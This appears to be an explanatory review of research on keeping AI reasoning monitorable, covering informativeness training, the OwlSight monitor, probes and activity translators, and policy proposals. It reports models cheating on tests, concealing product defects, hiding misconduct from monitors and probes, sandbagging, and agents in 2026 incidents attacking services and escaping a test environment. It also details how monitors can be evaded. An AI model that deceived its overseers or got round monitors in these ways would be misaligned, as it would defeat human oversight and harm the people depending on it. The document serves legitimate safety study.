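Researchers trained the first model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter reasoning. A language model then rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, shortening the reasoning lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training stage recovered 56 percent of that loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. It recovered 42 percent of the loss on a broad knowledge test and 24 percent on competition mathematics.

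These results don't fit the claim in the paper's summary that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability. The effect is small in absolute terms, at less than 0.2 points on the science questions, though gains were about the same size with two other judges. A simple reward for writing more did about as well, so the compression test provides little evidence for the information reward in particular.

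The other two tests are more convincing. One used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to pass visible programming tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor. The other used a version of GPT-OSS-120B that played a customer-service agent. Its developers had trained it on invented documents. Some taught it to conceal product defects, and others described a monitor that would shut it down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The model kept denying defects and became less open about this in its reasoning, although nobody had rewarded it for hiding anything. All figures are percentages.

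| | Programming, before | Programming, after | Customer service, before | Customer service, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated or denied a defect | 86.3 | 26.6 | 55.6 | 24.5 |
| Solved the problem or disclosed the defect | 11.2 | 48.6 | 17.3 | 74.6 |
| Share of misconduct the monitor caught | 1.4 | 37.4 | 39.5 | 93.1 |
| Misconduct that went unnoticed, as a share of all attempts | 85 | 17 | 34 | 2 |

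The last row follows from the first and third. In both cases, unnoticed misconduct fell because the model misbehaved less and the monitor caught more of what remained. False alarms in the programming test rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Reasoning length can't explain these results, since a model rewarded for reasoning at equal length about its programs still cheated 64 percent of the time, and the monitor caught only 4 percent of those cheats.

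Neither model fully recovered. In the programming test, the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. The customer-service model denied defects in a quarter of cases, compared with fewer than 1 percent for the original model.

Programming improved mostly because training replaced some of the damaged model's reasoning with kinds that could already lead it to write correct programs. This can help a developer whose model already has an honest way of working, but if a model could only cheat, training would have no honest reasoning to make more common.

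The penalty mattered a great deal in the programming test. Without it, the monitor caught 55 percent of cheats but wrongly flagged 20 percent of other programs, and the model solved only 21 percent of the problems. In the customer-service test the penalty was apparently a hindrance, since the model disclosed every defect without it. A developer would therefore have to tune the penalty's strength for each model, which is difficult without a trustworthy measure of misconduct.

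### Models with no deliberate damage

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary models. In one set of tests, they gave a small DeepSeek model harmful requests, and monitors had to predict from part of its reasoning whether the response would be unsafe. One monitor was a language model that read the text. Another was a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. The table gives each monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of safe responses and the percentage of unsafe responses it identified correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

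| Set of requests | Text monitor, before | Text monitor, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 80.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 73.6 |

The monitors did better even though the model's reasoning became slightly shorter. Unsafe responses also became rarer on the first two sets. The monitors improved partly because, before the training, the model sometimes planned in its reasoning to comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer, and it did this less often afterward.

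There is less evidence that the reasoning came to influence the answer more. Anwar and colleagues tested a 20-billion-parameter model on moral judgements with a misleading cue, using Du and colleagues' measure of consequential steps. The share of responses with at least one consequential step rose from 24 to 32 percent, but the margins of error overlap widely. The responses also became about twice as long, which gave them more chances to contain such a step.

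### How informative reasoning could still mislead

Mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another, so it can be high even when the reasoning is false. If a model always wrote "I'll solve this properly" before cheating and "I'll copy the answer" before honest work, its reasoning would predict its behaviour perfectly, but a monitor that read it literally would be wrong every time. The penalty on changed meanings discourages a model from inventing such a code during this stage. But it measures change from the model's starting point, so it also discourages the model from dropping any misleading code it already has.

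A more serious gap is that the reward can't encourage the model to disclose behaviour that never varies. In the earlier example, suppose all four attempts copy the expected answer in the same way. The program is then equally likely after every text, and the reward is zero whether or not the reasoning admits to copying. Similarly, the loan model that learned to approve every Canadian would get no reward for mentioning nationality, because the application alone determines its decision. The theory also misses this problem, because it assumes an ideal monitor that already knows how the model responds to each question. A real overseer doesn't know this, and would want the reasoning to mention nationality. The damaged programming model still solved 11 percent of its problems honestly, so its behaviour varied enough for the reward to have an effect.

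The reward could also encourage a model to announce trivial details of its output, such as variable names, or to draft the whole output in its reasoning. A draft would let a monitor see the program early, but it adds little to what the monitor could learn from the output. Anwar and colleagues found some copying of answers. When they removed the copied passages, the monitors did almost as well, so copying does not explain the gains. They did not run a similar test for trivial details.

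Finally, both papers concern properties that someone could determine from the question and the output. Deliberate underperformance can't be determined that way, because sabotage and honest failure could produce the same poor program. So text that predicts the program in detail might still omit why the model wrote it badly, which is what OpenAI needed to know about Astra.

The method also conflicts with the rule that developers should never reward reasoning text. It avoids the usual danger because its reward does not identify a monitor for the model to evade, and Anwar and colleagues' December summary presents it as a way to avoid training against the monitor. But a developer who adopts the method does put direct pressure on the reasoning, and can no longer promise outsiders that it applies none. It is unknown whether the gains would persist after further training for task reward or in a model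 that is trying to evade monitoring. The experiments used single answers, and extending them to agents that take many steps would take considerably more resources. The method is therefore promising for repairing a damaged model, but developers could not yet rely on it for a frontier model.

### A more flexible monitor

A developer can improve the monitor without changing the model it oversees. Most existing monitors look for one kind of misconduct, so checking for many kinds requires many monitors. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a single small model to look for whatever behaviour its prompt describes. The description can be specific ("did the professor's opinion move the model towards B?") or broad ("is the model giving in to outside pressure?").

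OwlSight has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 17,812 labelled examples. It receives the task and the reasoning but not the final answer or the results of any tools. For very long reasoning, it scores overlapping sections and averages the two highest scores, so the other sections don't mask one suspicious passage.

The test set contained 15,971 records in 11 categories, and the score was g-mean² multiplied by 100. With specific descriptions, OwlSight averaged 69.57, only slightly ahead of a much larger general model, Qwen3.8-Flash, at 68.25. The gap was wider with broad descriptions, where OwlSight averaged 66.80 and Qwen3.8-Flash averaged 55.09. Scores with specific descriptions varied widely between categories.

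| Category | OwlSight | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 96.8 | 95.6 |
| Jailbreaks (tricking a model into breaking its rules) | 93.0 | 90.9 |
| Sabotage | 85.5 | 95.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78.5 | 75.9 |
| Deception | 48.7 | 64.7 |
| Reward hacking (cheating to get a reward) | 18.0 | 43.9 |

Random flagging would score 25, so OwlSight did worse than chance on cheating, the behaviour most training experiments in this field study. A broad description raised its score to 40.9. OwlSight's advantage is that it covers many targets with few resources, but an overseer worried mainly about cheating or deception would do better with another monitor.

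Yan and colleagues then made the reasoning harder to read. When they compressed it, the average score fell from 69.57 to 65.54. When they weakened the cues related to the target without changing the meaning, it fell to 63.47. With broad descriptions, weakening the cues lowered the score more, from 66.80 to 56.35.

The claim that OwlSight is robust is based on tests that edited finished text without changing its meaning. Over thousands of attempts, training can reinforce whatever wording this monitor misses. The model can also learn to leave out the incriminating thought altogether. Shiromani and Richter edited finished text too, and their rewrites defeated the monitor almost completely in cases where only the reasoning revealed the cheating. Those are the cases that matter, and an average loss of 6 points is compatible with a much larger loss in them.

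The labels are another reason for doubt. When a record's final output can't settle whether misconduct took place, Yan and colleagues label the record based on its reasoning. If the reasoning omits the misconduct, the record is labeled clean, and the monitor's score doesn't drop for passing it. These labels can therefore measure how well a monitor detects misconduct that appears in the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning leaves misconduct out.

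### Watching actions or reading internal activity

If a model's reasoning becomes less informative, an overseer needs other evidence. AISI's May 2026 report on oversight lists five possibilities: a model's behaviour, its reasoning, its internal activity, the design of its memory, and training that makes it more honest. Monitoring behaviour and monitoring internal activity are the most direct substitutes for monitoring reasoning.

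Monitoring actions is useful because most serious harm requires an action. An agent can leave a data theft out of its reasoning, but it still has to send the data somewhere. However, a monitor that sees only actions often sees the decisive step only as it happens, and may not recognise its purpose. That is presumably why GPT-6 Astra, acting as a monitor, caught far more sabotage when it could also read the reasoning. Yan and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis of the attack on Hugging Face, which indicated that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. When a model quietly does poor work, there may be no suspicious action to detect.

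A model's internal activity exists whether or not the model writes anything, so in principle it could reveal a plan before the first action. The probe in Anwar and colleagues' tests was more accurate than the text monitor on all three sets of requests, both before and after training. But the probe had learned from labelled examples of safe and unsafe responses, while the text monitor had only instructions. An overseer looking for a new kind of misconduct has no such examples. Probes also produce only a score, which a person can't check by reading.

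A tool that translates internal activity into ordinary sentences could address both problems, because people can read the sentences, which might describe misconduct that nobody had thought to look for. But such a translation is another readable intermediate, with the weaknesses of the others. The model produces its answer from the activity and never uses the translation, so the translation is not a bottleneck and editing it would not change the answer, as with the side-by-side concept lists that Koh and colleagues described.

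The translation can also be plausible but false. A translator that has learned what models usually represent in a given situation could produce a believable description from the prompt alone, much as scene graph generators predict relations from object names. An experimenter could test for this by giving the translator the activity from a different prompt and checking whether the description changes to match. They could also plant a known fact or goal in the model and count how often it appears in the translation.

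Translations may also contain hidden content if the developer rewards the translator when a second network can reconstruct the original activity from its output. CycleGAN had a similar reconstruction objective and learned to hide photographs in street maps. Rewording each translation before the reconstruction would show how much of the information lies in the stated meaning. If a developer rewards the model for translations that look harmless, the model may learn to change its activity so that the translator misses what matters. Some of Taufeeque and colleagues' models learned to hide their cheating from detectors that read internal activity.

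### Who pays for monitorability

None of these methods helps if developers decide that keeping reasoning readable isn't worth the drawbacks. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not sacrifice scrutiny for new capabilities. They begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outsiders' servers and sent a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment and hacked several companies. After such incidents, investigators need to establish what an agent was trying to do, and its reasoning may be the best record.

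IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* uses the term *monitorability tax* for the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable, and compares this cost with the benefit to society. The largest part may be the savings a developer gives up, since a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words might perform as well for less money. The compression experiment gives a small example, in which recovering 56 percent of the lost monitorability on science questions meant giving up a fifth of the saving in length. Running monitors and arranging outside reviews also cost money.

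IAPS describes keeping reasoning readable as a coordination problem. Suppose switching to unreadable reasoning would save a developer $50 million a year but cause $200 million in expected harm, $20 million of which would fall on the developer. The developer would gain $30 million while society lost overall, and a developer that refused to switch might lose customers to a cheaper rival. If the saving were only $5 million, the developer would lose $15 million by switching, and a voluntary agreement might be enough to keep reasoning readable. The larger the saving, the stronger the case for domestic law or an international agreement that binds competitors too. Nobody has published a good estimate of the saving for a frontier model.

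Several proposals start with disclosure, which is less burdensome for developers than giving up a design. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers let outsiders examine their models' reasoning and publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misconduct, and how much access to the reasoning improves that detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them published all four.

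Redwood Research wants outside reviewers to examine, perhaps every six months, how far each company's model designs allow reasoning that never appears as text. The reviews would cover internal prototypes near the frontier, and companies could remove trade secrets from the public version. Reviewers could use Redwood Research's method for measuring *opaque serial depth*, a Google DeepMind concept that approximates how many dependent steps a model can take without writing them down. Such a review could have checked Jakub Pachocki's statement about the depth of OpenAI's models, but it would not have detected Astra's greater control over what it writes, which depends on training as well as design.

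*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes regulating results instead of methods, by letting companies use new models internally only if the models do well enough in tests of auditing and monitoring. Supporters of neuralese, which is reasoning in a model's internal numbers, expect better interpretability tools to make it auditable, and supporters of training on reasoning expect it to make models more open. If either group is right, its models should pass. This leaves developers free to find the most efficient way to keep their models monitorable, but the proposal depends entirely on the tests. Zhou and Tao found that a monitor's score can be close to zero while the model still cheats, so a company would also have to measure misconduct without relying on the monitor.
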